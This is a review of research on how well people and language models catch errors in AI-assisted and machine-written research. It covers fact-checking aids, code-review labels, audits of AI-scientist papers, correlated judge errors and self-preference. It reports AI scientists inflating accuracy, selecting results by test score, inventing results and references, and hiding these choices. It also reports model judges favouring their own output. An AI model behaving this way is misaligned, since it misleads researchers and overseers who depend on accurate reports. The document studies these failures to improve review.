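Another approach is to show people the model's evidence but not its verdict. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on fact-checking in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). They built an AI checker that takes a sentence from a chatbot's answer, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. On 1,918 sentences, the checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people.

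The researchers then compared nine ways of presenting the checker's work against giving people no help, using a different group of about 72 people for each. The main analysis covers the 280 sentences on which the checker was least confident. The checker was right on only about 60% of these, so people had plenty of bad advice to resist.

Showing people only search results and quotations worked best. Where the checker's verdict was right, their accuracy was 79.3%, up from 71.3% without help. Where it was wrong, they did no worse than people without help (64.0% compared with 61.5%). Adding the checker's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right, but made people significantly less accurate than those without help when it was wrong, so the two effects largely cancelled out. Showing the verdict alone did not significantly reduce accuracy, but showing it with a confidence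 score did.

People who saw the full reasoning relied on it too much despite written warnings. Everyone who got help read that the summary and evidence could mislead them, and those who saw a verdict read that it might be incorrect.

The advantage of showing evidence alone needs confirmation. Overall accuracy rose from 69.3% to 73.3% (p = 0.023), a difference that would not pass a strict correction for comparing nine designs. The advantage also faded as people gained experience. In a later round with the same pool of people, individuals' unaided accuracy on the full set had risen to 82.7%. On the least certain sentences, quotations no longer improved accuracy, and the full output with verdicts and confidence scores significantly reduced it.

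Jain and colleagues also tried accepting the checker's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and giving the remaining cases to people, who decided by majority vote. This gave 89.3% accuracy, or 91.3% when the people saw quotations. Practice may explain part of that two-point gain, because people without help reached 90.3% in the later round. Shi and colleagues tried similar ways of choosing between human and AI answers on their own questions, and the best rules averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two sources.

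Quotations may help because they make checking easy. In *Trusting the Tool* (2026), Liu and Gao cite research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when verifying the AI's answer was easy compared with solving the task alone, and other research in which explanations increased over-reliance. The explanations in the meal experiment did little to help people check the AI, because they described the suggested replacements, while the AI's mistake was in recognizing what was on the plate. A quotation from a paper, or a short program that reproduces a bug, lets a reviewer check the critique itself.

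Checks that take little effort mainly prevent errors of commission. They don't help with a fault the model never mentioned, since there is no critique to check. A fixed list of questions, like the one the law students had, can help people catch such faults.

### Labels and warnings

Some companies require developers to label AI-generated code so that colleagues will review it carefully. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) used an eye tracker to study how such labels affect reviewers. They asked 32 software practitioners, with an average of seven years' experience, to review four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all the code before AI coding tools were common. The researchers added faults and labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. They rotated the labels so that some participants saw a passage with a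 label and others saw it without one.

The study measured fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot, and saccades, the jumps between them. The total length of the fixations shows how long someone looked at a passage, and shorter saccades suggest closer reading.

Participants looked longer at labelled code. They spent about 15 seconds (60%) more on a complex 25-line passage, but the difference was negligible for very short passages. The length of their eye jumps did not change, so Khojah and colleagues conclude that people took more time but did not read more thoroughly.

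That conclusion relies heavily on the length of the jumps as a measure of thoroughness. Khojah and colleagues themselves cite a study in which people who looked longer at buggy code found more bugs. They did not count how many of the added faults their participants found, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the extra time was useful. Besides naming an author, the label highlighted the passage and included the prompt that had supposedly produced it. Fourteen participants used the prompt in their review, some of them to check whether the code matched it. Either the highlighting or the prompt could have held people's attention even if they didn't distrust AI.

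In interviews, 20 participants said they had judged labelled and unlabelled code by the same standards. The other 12 had changed what they looked for. Those who trusted AI more tended to check style and consistency, and those who trusted it less focused on logic. Reviewers who see a label may therefore look for the mistakes they already expect from a machine.

The participants reviewed code they believed a model had written, not code that a model had reviewed. The label gave them a reason to be suspicious, whereas a favourable model review could reassure them. How people respond to a reassuring review of code remains to be tested, but Liu and Gao tested how models respond to reassurance. They gave models pairs of C and C++ functions, one with a security flaw and one with the flaw repaired, along with notes from a program that analyses code. Some notes falsely listed a missing safety check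 as present. These false assurances reduced detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms, which listed a present check as missing, never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it.

Instructions to treat the notes with caution did not reliably help. For one model, accuracy when the notes gave false assurances rose by 12 points after a separate step checked each note against the code and showed which ones had failed. The gain for a second model was half as large and not statistically significant. If people react the same way, the most dangerous sentence in a model's review may be one that calls the statistics sound, because readers have less reason to check a reassurance than a complaint.

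### Measuring vigilance in ordinary work

Researchers plant errors to test reviewers, and a journal or software team could do the same to monitor how carefully people search for errors from month to month. The team would add known mistakes to a few papers or programs, have the model review them, and remove the mistakes after people had submitted their own reviews. It could then calculate three of the quantities in the formula from the results.

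- The share of planted errors that the model flags is r.
- The share of those flags that people accept is a.
- The share of the remaining errors that people find is h′.

To estimate h, the team could withhold the model's review from a random selection of the altered papers. This might also keep people alert. According to *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, intermittently returning control to the operator can prevent complacency. That evidence comes from general research on automation. For reviewers of papers or code, both planted errors and withheld reviews remain proposals.

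The method needs more errors than most individual reviewers will ever see. In the example with easy and hard errors, an alert person finds 27% of what the model missed, and the break-even point is 19%. With 100 planted errors that the model missed, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points, slightly too large to tell 27% from 19%, so a team would have to pool results from many reviewers.

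Knowing about the planted errors may make reviewers more careful, which would distort an experiment but is part of the purpose here. The errors have to be realistic, or reviewers will learn to spot the planted ones and miss the real ones.

### Loss of skill

Vigilance can drop within a single review, whereas skill would decline over months or years. There is little direct evidence that reviewers lose skill by working with models. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that people may adopt AI faster than they develop the skills to review and debug code. Liu and Gao cite a study of office work in which people who had fluent AI help came away with a strong sense of understanding but learned the least. Both findings concern people failing to acquire skills, so they don't show that experienced reviewers get worse.

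In a study by Jain and colleagues, online participants who checked facts improved considerably with practice, which suggests that checking is a skill people can learn. Some practised with the AI's help and others without it, but the study did not compare how much each group learned.

A loss of skill could also make a model's review look more useful than it is. Suppose reviewers who once found 40% of errors alone find only 30% alone after a year of using a model, and find 10% of the errors it misses when they work with it. With r at 30% and a at 90%, they find 34% of errors with the model's review. A comparison made that year would show a four-point gain from the review, although the same people found 40% before they had it. A team can detect this decline only if it measures how well its reviewers work alone before it introduces the model.

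## Whether model reviewers catch the faults of machine-written research

In machine-written research, language models produce most of the experiments and text. Some systems, often called AI scientists, go from an idea to a finished paper without human help. A model reviewer might miss the faults in such a paper because the paper contains no evidence of them, in which case a careful human reader would miss them too. Or the reviewer might fail to recognize evidence that is there, perhaps because a similar model wrote the paper and has the same blind spots. Giving the reviewer the code and logs should help with missing evidence, but not with shared blind spots.

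### An audit of 140 machine-written papers

FARS, an AI scientist developed by Analemma, wrote 166 papers on AI and machine learning in 417 hours, for about $1,120 each. Its developers (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *FARS*) kept every paper, including the weak ones, along with the plans, code, logs and results behind it. Fifty-five volunteers they recruited, all with reviewing experience, wrote 282 reviews of 140 papers. The reviewers had to check each paper's claims against its code, experiment logs and raw outputs, and look for eight kinds of fault.

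Claude Opus 4.6 later sorted the written comments by kind of fault. The table's last column shows how many of the reviews that mentioned a fault also formally reported an integrity violation. Under the instructions, reviewers were to report violations only for deception or for claims that the artifacts contradicted.

| Fault | Reviews that mention it (of 282) | Of these, reported a violation |
|---|---|---|
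| Biased experiments, such as unfair comparisons or suppressed bad runs | 64 (22.7%) | 22 |
| Contradictions, such as two figures for the same quantity | 37 (13.1%) | 19 |
| Vague or overconfident writing | 31 (11.0%) | 4 |
| Methods or baselines that don't exist or don't match the code | 22 (7.8%) | 20 |
| Invented or untraceable results | 21 (7.4%) | 16 |
| Invented or misused references | 16 (5.7%) | 13 |
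| Mathematical or logical errors | 7 (2.5%) | 3 |
| False claims of novelty | 5 (1.8%) | 1 |

Forty-four percent of the reviews described at least one of these faults. Reviewers reported violations in 39 (28%) of the papers they reviewed.

Tang and colleagues conclude that the audit reliably caught the worst faults, because reviewers who mentioned them nearly always reported a violation. But that shows only how seriously reviewers took the faults they noticed. Nobody had a full list of the faults, so the audit can't measure recall. In at least 31 of the 39 papers, only one reviewer reported a violation. Many papers had just one reviewer, but reviewers of the same paper could also disagree. Of one paper's three reviewers, two gave it a 6, the threshold for acceptance, and the third gave it a 4. Only one of the three raised concerns about its artifacts.

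The audit was not purely human either, since 74.5% of the reviews disclosed help from a language model, mostly for polishing and summarizing.

Results from an older system suggest that invented numbers can be much more common. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an independent evaluation of The AI Scientist, which the company Sakana introduced in 2024. Five of the system's 12 experiments failed because of coding errors, and four of the seven resulting papers contained wrong or invented numbers.

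Tang and colleagues also had an automatic reviewer, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, score the FARS papers. Its scores averaged 5.00 out of 10, compared with 3.23 from the volunteers, but it gave fewer high scores. Only 1.8% of papers got a 6 or more from it, while 11.4% averaged 6 from the volunteers. The automatic reviewer scored only the papers, whereas the volunteers could also open the code and logs, so its higher average could come from leniency, missing evidence or both.

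### What the finished paper leaves out

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined how faults arise in two AI scientists, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task in which the systems had to work out the hidden rule behind sequences of coloured shapes, so neither could have seen it in training.

In one experiment, researchers secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the answers in the test data at random. Even a program that had learned the rule perfectly should then score only about 80% or 70%. In four of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported an accuracy between 97% and 100%. It had used a small part of the data or generated an easier set of its own, without looking at the test answers, and it did not always disclose this in the finished papers.

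The systems also let test scores influence which study they reported. Luo and colleagues gave each system five studies to choose from, ranked from best to worst on every measure. They then reversed the test scores, so that the study with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. The AI Scientist v2 never picked that study before the change, but picked it 49% of the time afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%. Picking the study with the best test score inflates the reported accuracy, and a reader who sees only that study can't tell how many others there were.

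A language model can describe a flawed experiment as fluently as a sound one. The text may name the right dataset, explain the method and present a tidy table even if the program didn't use that dataset. Neither an ordinary reader nor a model given the same PDF can tell from the prose that something is wrong.

To measure how much the missing material matters, Luo and colleagues built 200 test cases for each of four faults, using projects by the two systems. Half the cases contained the fault. Where a fault was rare or absent, they added it by hand. For example, they changed a program so that its training data included the test data, and altered the logs to match. Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged each case from the paper alone, and again with the code and logs. Both times, it had a description of the task and rules for spotting the fault.

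| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with code and logs | Faulty cases caught, with code and logs | Sound cases flagged, with code and logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Leaking test data into training | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Misusing measures of performance | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Selecting results by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
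| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78% | 30% |

Gemini did about as well as chance when given only the paper, and improved significantly on all four faults when given the code and logs. Liu and colleagues quote overall accuracies of 53.7% and 81.5% for the same comparison and date the study to 2026, so their figures probably come from a revised version.

Gemini's result when it saw only the paper is weak evidence of its ability. Where the researchers had put the fault into the code and logs, the paper would have looked much the same without it, so a person would probably have had to guess too. No people took the test, so it can't show whether they would have used the artifacts better than Gemini did.

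Gemini 2.5 Flash still raised many false alarms when it had access to the artifacts. If one project in ten had a given fault, only about 22% of its flags would be right. It is an old and relatively small model, so a current one may do better. But *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites a test on statistical scripts in which model reviewers found nearly all the planted flaws and also flagged 17% to 50% of the correct scripts.

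### Papers with invented results

In *LLM-REval* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025), model reviewers compared machine-written papers with human ones. The researchers extracted keywords from 100 human-written ICLR submissions, and DeepSeek models wrote new papers from those keywords. Real experiments would have taken too long, so none were run. Instead, the models predicted the results and wrote them up in the format of an ordinary ICLR paper.

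Another copy of a DeepSeek model acted as the reviewers and the area chair. It scored pairs of papers on the same keywords, one written by a machine and one by humans. The machine-written paper scored higher in 66% of pairs and the human one in 26%. The same review program had performed reasonably on human papers alone, matching ICLR's decisions on 73.7% of a balanced sample.

People who evaluated papers from the experiment did not share the model's preference for machine-written ones. Li, Gu and colleagues attribute the preference partly to the style of the machine-written text, which was more concise and used more varied and complex language. People also considered some human-written papers on matters such as risk and fairness valuable, but the model kept giving them low scores even after several revisions. DeepSeek models both wrote and reviewed the machine-written papers, so a preference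 for their own kind of output could also have contributed.

Neither the model nor the people could have checked the invented results against logs, so that can't explain why they judged the papers differently. But the experiment measured overall preference, and people may have preferred the human-written papers for their ideas without suspecting that the results in the others were invented.

Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, collected machine-written papers from many research groups. Each paper had to have an AI system as its main author. In *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025), the organizers report that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 reviewed all 253 complete submissions. Human experts then assessed the 79 papers with the highest average scores, without seeing the model reviews.

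| Reviewer | Average score, all submissions (1 to 6) | Average distance from the expert's score, top 79 papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

The models did catch some contradictions. In one paper, all three flagged mismatches between the abstract and the body, including conflicting claims about which gene best indicated a patient's prognosis. In another, a model found that a statistic was 0.0148 in the text but 0.005 in a table. Such contradictions were the second most common fault in the FARS audit, and a reviewer can find them without any artifacts.

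Gemini was sometimes far too generous. It called one paper "technically flawless", while the human expert suspected that its authors had left some experiments unfinished or presented only the positive results. The expert had noticed that the analysis did not fully cover the three datasets, a warning sign visible in the paper itself.

Experts did not score the other 174 submissions, so the conference's results cannot show how many faults the models missed or how many sound papers they rejected.

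A simple check showed that invented references were widespread. A separate program searched the web for every reference and failed to find at least one in about 56% of the submissions. Some of these references may exist but be hard to find, so this figure is an estimate of how many papers need checking.

Liu and colleagues cite adversarial tests in which model reviewers also accepted a large share of wholly fabricated papers, sometimes after raising doubts about the papers' integrity.

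### Opposite conclusions that reviewers passed

A paper can also mislead even when its numbers are real and its code matches its description. Most datasets can be analysed in many reasonable ways, and a researcher can try dozens before choosing one to report. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) tested whether reviewers notice when an AI agent picks an analysis to suit a belief.

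Researchers gave agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 four questions on which researchers disagree, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. For each question, 20 agents received a short paragraph stating one belief, and another 20 received a paragraph stating the opposite. All had the same data and instruction to analyse it rigorously, and none was told to reach a particular result. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 for its report. Before the final assessment, other agents criticized the reports and the researchers had them revised.

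Agents with opposing beliefs reached systematically different conclusions on all four questions. On immigration, the gap between the two groups was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views who had analysed the same data in an earlier study. A smaller gap remained when Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any real link between immigration and attitudes to welfare.

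The groups' results were nearly identical at first but diverged over the ten rounds. When a simple model suggested that immigration slightly lowered support for welfare, an agent with anti-immigration views took this as evidence for its position. An agent with pro-immigration views saw much the same result, attributed it to differences between countries and adjusted for them. Either response is defensible on its own. The agents then widened the gap by choosing final analyses that fitted their beliefs better than their average analysis did.

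GPT-5.4 and people with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields reviewed the reported analyses. They received a summary of the data, the sample, the variables, the statistical model and other details that a published paper would normally give. They judged whether any error was serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. GPT-5.4 passed 137 of the 160 analyses (86%). Three people reviewed each of 40 analyses, and a majority passed 31 of them (78%).

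So people largely shared this failure with the model. But the summaries did not include the 99 other analyses each agent had tried, or their order. Both kinds of reviewer could judge whether the chosen method was acceptable, but could not see why the agent had chosen it, so the study is poor evidence for a blind spot.

When GPT-5.4 and the people objected, they seem to have objected to different analyses. GPT-5.4 agreed with the human majority on 28 of the 40 analyses (70%), which is about what chance would produce if it passed these 40 at the same rate as the full set. Miao and colleagues found moderate agreement (0.52) using a different statistic, which Kim, Yoon and colleagues also prefer.

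Selective analysis is an old problem in human research, but agents make it much cheaper. Each agent's search took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. The low cost also lets a checker have agents run many reasonable analyses and see where the published result falls among them. When Miao and colleagues did this for the human immigration study, 13.5% of the reported analyses fell in the most extreme 5% of the range, more than double the share expected if researchers had picked analyses at random.

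### Missing evidence or a shared blind spot?

There is stronger evidence that reviewers miss faults because they lack information than because they share a blind spot. When Luo and colleagues tested the same model on the same cases and changed only the material it could read, its accuracy rose by 23 percentage points. The failure to spot selective analysis also fits this explanation, because neither people nor the model could see which analyses had been tried.

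Missing evidence does not explain every missed fault. FARS has its own model checkers, which compare a paper's numbers with the saved outputs and look for overstated claims before the paper is finished. The volunteers still found invented or untraceable results, so the checkers had missed some faults despite having access to the evidence. At Agents4Science, Gemini praised a paper whose weaknesses an expert could see in the text.

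These failures show that some models check poorly, but not that models in general share a blind spot with machine authors. GPT-5 and Claude reviewed the same submissions as Gemini and came much closer to the experts' scores. GPT-5 was also the harshest of the three, although 62.5% of the accepted papers listed a GPT model among their authors. To test for a shared blind spot, researchers would have to give several companies' models and human reviewers the same faulty papers, with the same artifacts, and see whether the models miss faults that the people find. Varying which company's model wrote each paper would also help.

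For now, reviewers often can't get the evidence they need. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 24 automated research systems and found released code for 83% of them, but the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. A reviewer with only the code could find the misplaced blur filter in the image classifier example, but would need the logs of all 50 classifiers to find out that the team had trained that many and reported the best five.

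## Errors that models share, and models' preference for their own output

A second model is a useful check on the first only if it doesn't make the same mistakes. Two models can have different kinds of similarity, which are easy to confuse.

- They can raise the same issues. Two models may both object that the image-classifier team used only one test set. The objection is sound, but hearing it twice adds nothing.
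- They can make the same mistakes. Both may overlook the misplaced blur filter, or both may call a correct average wrong. Researchers speak of correlated errors when models go wrong on the same items more often than independent reviewers would.
- A model can prefer its own work. If it wrote the paper, it may judge the paper more favourably than other models do. Researchers call this self-preference.

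### How often two models give the same wrong answer

Two good models agree on most questions because both are right, so their overall agreement is a poor measure of shared mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used results from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

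| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer when both were wrong (average pair) | 60% | 42% |
| Expected if models picked wrong answers at random | 33% | 13% |

When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company. The difference was about seven percentage points on Hugging Face and two on Helm, after adjusting for accuracy and other features. Models with the same base architecture or of similar size also shared more errors. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

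However, models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than random guessing would produce. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people would tend to choose them too. An error in the answer key would also make good models appear to share a mistake. The study shows that models' errors are far from independent, but it doesn't show that models share more errors than people do.

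When one model judges another, it will accept a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company. The judges understated the accuracy of stronger models, because a judge can't recognize a correct answer to a question it gets wrong itself.

### What nine judges are worth

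People often use a panel of models in the hope that their errors will cancel out. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much correlated errors reduce a panel's value. For each judge, Kohli recorded a 1 for every item it got wrong and a 0 for every item it got right, then calculated the correlation between each pair of judges. A correlation of 0 means that two judges' errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they always go wrong together. With n judges and an average correlation of c,

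effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × c).

The formula for the number of effective votes comes from the statistician Leslie Kish's work on surveys. Averaging n independent and equally noisy verdicts reduces the variance to 1/n of a single verdict's. If each pair of verdicts has correlation c, the variance falls only to (1 + (n − 1) × c)/n of a single verdict's. The number of effective votes is the number of independent judges whose average would have the same variance.

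Kohli asked nine models from seven families to pick the better of two chatbot answers in 1,000 cases. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.44, which made the panel equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44), or about two, independent votes. Adding more judges with equally correlated errors would help little, because the panel could never exceed the equivalent of 1 / 0.44, or about 2.3, independent votes. On three tests of reasoning about short texts, the panel was equivalent to between 2.2 and 2.5 independent votes.

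The panel's majority vote was less accurate than its best single member on three of the four tests, and only 0.2 percentage points more accurate on the fourth. On the main reasoning test, the judges agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9% of those 319. Kohli estimates that independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

In the reasoning tests, the "correct" answer was the majority view of 100 people, so models that shared a defensible minority reading also counted as sharing an error. This scoring can't explain the result for chatbot answers, where the test had fixed correct answers. Kohli did not test code review, and notes that the correlation may differ there.

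The evidence conflicts on how much it helps to use models from different developers. On Kohli's main test, the average correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same family and 0.39 for two from different families. The most closely correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers and had a correlation of 0.60. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels in online shops, found a larger gap, with 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Its 21 judge configurations were largely redundant, worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel was still more accurate than any single judge.

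### When a model judges its own work

An early study, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery et al., 2024), distinguished self-preference from self-recognition, a model's ability to tell its own text from text by people or other models. A model can prefer its own text without recognizing it.

Self-preference is hard to measure because a model's own answer may really be better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that much of the self-preference in capable models was legitimate, meaning that their own answers were better. Harmful self-preference appeared mainly on tasks where the judge itself had done badly. Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but favoured their own answers more strongly when those answers were wrong. Judges showed less harmful self-preference when they reasoned at length before deciding.

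*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) separated quality from preference by having different judges compare the same answers. It tested four families of older open models, and no judge rated its own answers, only those of another model in the same family and of models in other families. The Qwen judge favoured Qwen's answers in 62% of comparisons and other families' answers in 46%, a gap of 16 points. The other three judges also favoured Qwen's answers, in 54% of comparisons, so only about eight points of the gap reflect a preference for the family. The average family preference across the four families was 6.7 points.

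Familiarity may explain part of this preference. A language model assigns a probability to each successive piece of text, and the judges' probabilities were about twice as high for answers from their own family. Adjusting for this difference removed 61% of the measured effect, although that doesn't prove familiarity caused it. Familiarity would also help explain why hiding the author's name does little to reduce the preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and hiding the names removed only about 8% of the bias.

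*Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges favoured output from their own model families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not.

For code, tests can show whether a judge's verdict is right. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked models whether programs for 177 problems would pass 5,685 tests. For the tests that a program failed, they counted how often the judge said it had passed. GPT-5 made this mistake about 20 times as often with its own programs as with those of unrelated models. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the ratio was 1.8, and for several other models it was close to 1.

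The ratio of 20 sounds worse than it is, because 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were correct. GPT-5 also probably failed on harder problems than the weaker models did, and such failures are harder to spot. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference remains after controlling for difficulty, but it may not come from a preference for GPT-5's own style. A model that misunderstands a problem may write the wrong program and then approve it because of the same misunderstanding. This kind of test can't distinguish such correlated errors from self-preference.

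There is less evidence for research papers. Baumann, Pei and colleagues, in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, had GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 rewrite 60 ICLR submissions to earn higher scores without new experiments. Model reviewers scored the rewritten papers an average of 0.45 points higher on a ten-point scale. GPT reviewers tended to raise scores more than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, as self-preference would predict. But only GPT models did the rewriting, so GPT reviewers might have responded just as strongly to rewrites by Claude.

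### How much AI reviews resemble one another

Baumann and colleagues also measured the similarity of 75,800 reviews from ICLR 2026, using Pangram's labels to identify the AI-generated ones. A program turned each review into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content and wording. Identical texts would have a similarity of 1. Fully AI-generated reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.486, compared with 0.467 for all other reviews. The difference is small, but it appeared in all 21 of the conference's subject areas.

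The researchers then had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 60 of the papers, and the differences were larger.

| Reviews compared | Human | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different papers | 0.470 | 0.553 | 0.646 |
| Same paper | 0.811 | 0.882 (both models together) | |

Stock phrases account for some of the similarity. GPT-5.1's most common one, "if not, can you comment on", appeared in its reviews of 13% of the papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews appeared for fewer than 1% of papers.

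Embeddings reflect wording as well as substance, so two reviews can score as similar but make different criticisms. The simulated reviewers also all had the same instructions, which probably made them more alike than reviewers in ordinary use. But the gap grew when Baumann and colleagues compared only the weaknesses and questions in each review. Models also partly repeat one another's individual criticisms. In the study by Kim, Yoon and colleagues, one model made 27% of the human reviewers' criticisms and three models together made 46%, far less than three times as many.

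### Why pooling still finds more errors

Despite this overlap, combining different systems finds considerably more errors than using one alone. In Litvak's test, the best system caught 71 of the 100 planted errors, and all the systems together caught 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors.

This is consistent with Kohli's result, because several judges that share a mistake can outvote one that is right, whereas a pooled list includes every item that at least one reviewer flags. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 items are faulty, and that each of two reviewers flags half the faulty items and 20% of the sound ones. The table compares independent reviewers with reviewers whose errors have a correlation of 0.4 on both faulty and sound items.

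| Items to follow up | Faulty items flagged (of 100) | Sound items flagged (of 900) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer's flags | 50 | 180 | 22% |
| Flags by either, correlated | 65 | 266 | 20% |
| Flags by either, independent | 75 | 324 | 19% |
| Flags by both, correlated | 35 | 94 | 27% |
| Flags by both, independent | 25 | 36 | 41% |

The correlated pair still finds 15 more errors than one reviewer, because each finds some that the other misses. But each also raises false alarms that the other doesn't, so the pair flags 86 more sound items, and only about one in seven of the additional flags is right. Someone who pooled the 11 systems in Litvak's main comparison would have had 3,641 comments on ten papers to check, including duplicates.

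Following up only the flags that both reviewers raise reduces false alarms but misses many real errors. Correlation between the reviewers also reduces the benefit of this approach the most. Requiring agreement would raise precision from 22% to 41% if the reviewers were independent, but raises it only to 27% for the correlated pair.

### Choosing a reviewer from another developer

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude plus one by another developer's model found 56.7%. Two reviews by Claude shared 52% of their findings, while reviews by different models shared 37% to 46%.

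However, the mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so part of its advantage may come from adding a stronger reviewer. Song also could not verify all the records of Claude's reviews. Because the errors were planted, the experiment doesn't show whether Claude overlooks mistakes it makes naturally.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested model reviewers on naturally occurring mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote programs for 116 competition problems. Each model then reviewed both sets without running the programs, and submitted either the original or a corrected version of each program.

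| Author | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Programs put right | Programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it broke 13 correct ones and repaired only three incorrect ones, so a reviewer from a different developer does not guarantee better results than self-review. GPT-5.5 also corrected many of its own mistakes, which shows that self-review can help. The harm to Claude's programs was partly due to the set-up, in which the reviewer's version automatically replaced the original. A person reading GPT-5.5's objections could have rejected the wrong ones.

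The best choice of reviewer depends on the purpose of the review. Someone who wants a longer list of possible faults will probably gain more from a strong model by another developer than from running the first model again, provided they have time to check the extra false alarms. Another developer's model is less useful for confirming a particular fault, because models from different developers often make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent reviewers. For scoring machine-written papers or choosing between them, a model from a different family than the one that wrote them avoids the most direct form of self-preference, which mostly persists when the author's name is hidden. But if the only outside model is much weaker, its additional mistakes may do more harm than the bias it avoids.

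## Requiring critiques that carry evidence and can be run

People can require a critique to come with a witness, meaning evidence that lets someone else check it, instead of asking a second model to confirm it. A witness may be a quotation, a counterexample or a failing test. A critique is executable if its witness is a program that anyone can run to confirm or refute the critique.

### What makes a critique valid

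Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, define such critiques formally. They wanted to compare models on mathematics too hard for people to mark against an answer key. People may not have time to check a 50-page proof, but once a critic points to a suspicious step, they can often tell whether it follows from the previous one.

They define a critique as a claim together with a witness. A verifier, human or machine, examines the witness within a fixed budget and returns a verdict of upheld, rejected or unresolved. The critique is valid only if the verifier upholds it. The definition assumes that verifiers never uphold a bad witness, but people and models sometimes do.

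A critic can make three types of claim.

- Incorrect: the answer contains a specific error. The witness might be a counterexample, a failing test or two statements that contradict each other.
- Ill-posed: the question itself is faulty. The witness might be two reasonable readings of the question that lead to different answers.
- Unverifiable as written: the answer leaves out something a checker needs. The witness identifies the gap, such as an undefined symbol or a major claim without a justification.

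Marro and colleagues turned these rules into a contest between models. A model loses if the verifier confirms an error or a gap in its answer, so it can't protect a weak answer by leaving out the difficult steps. If reviewers applied the same rule to papers, authors couldn't avoid criticism by withholding their code.

An answer that survives criticism has not been refuted, but it may still be wrong. Eight models wrote 352 questions and answered one another's. GPT-5.4 later compared pairs of surviving answers to the same question and judged 160 of 3,779 pairs (4%) incompatible. At least one answer in each incompatible pair must be wrong, so some errors had escaped every critic. The share of incompatible pairs was 14% to 18% among pairs that included an answer by GPT-3.5, a much older model, and at most 0.4% among pairs in which both answers came from the strongest models.

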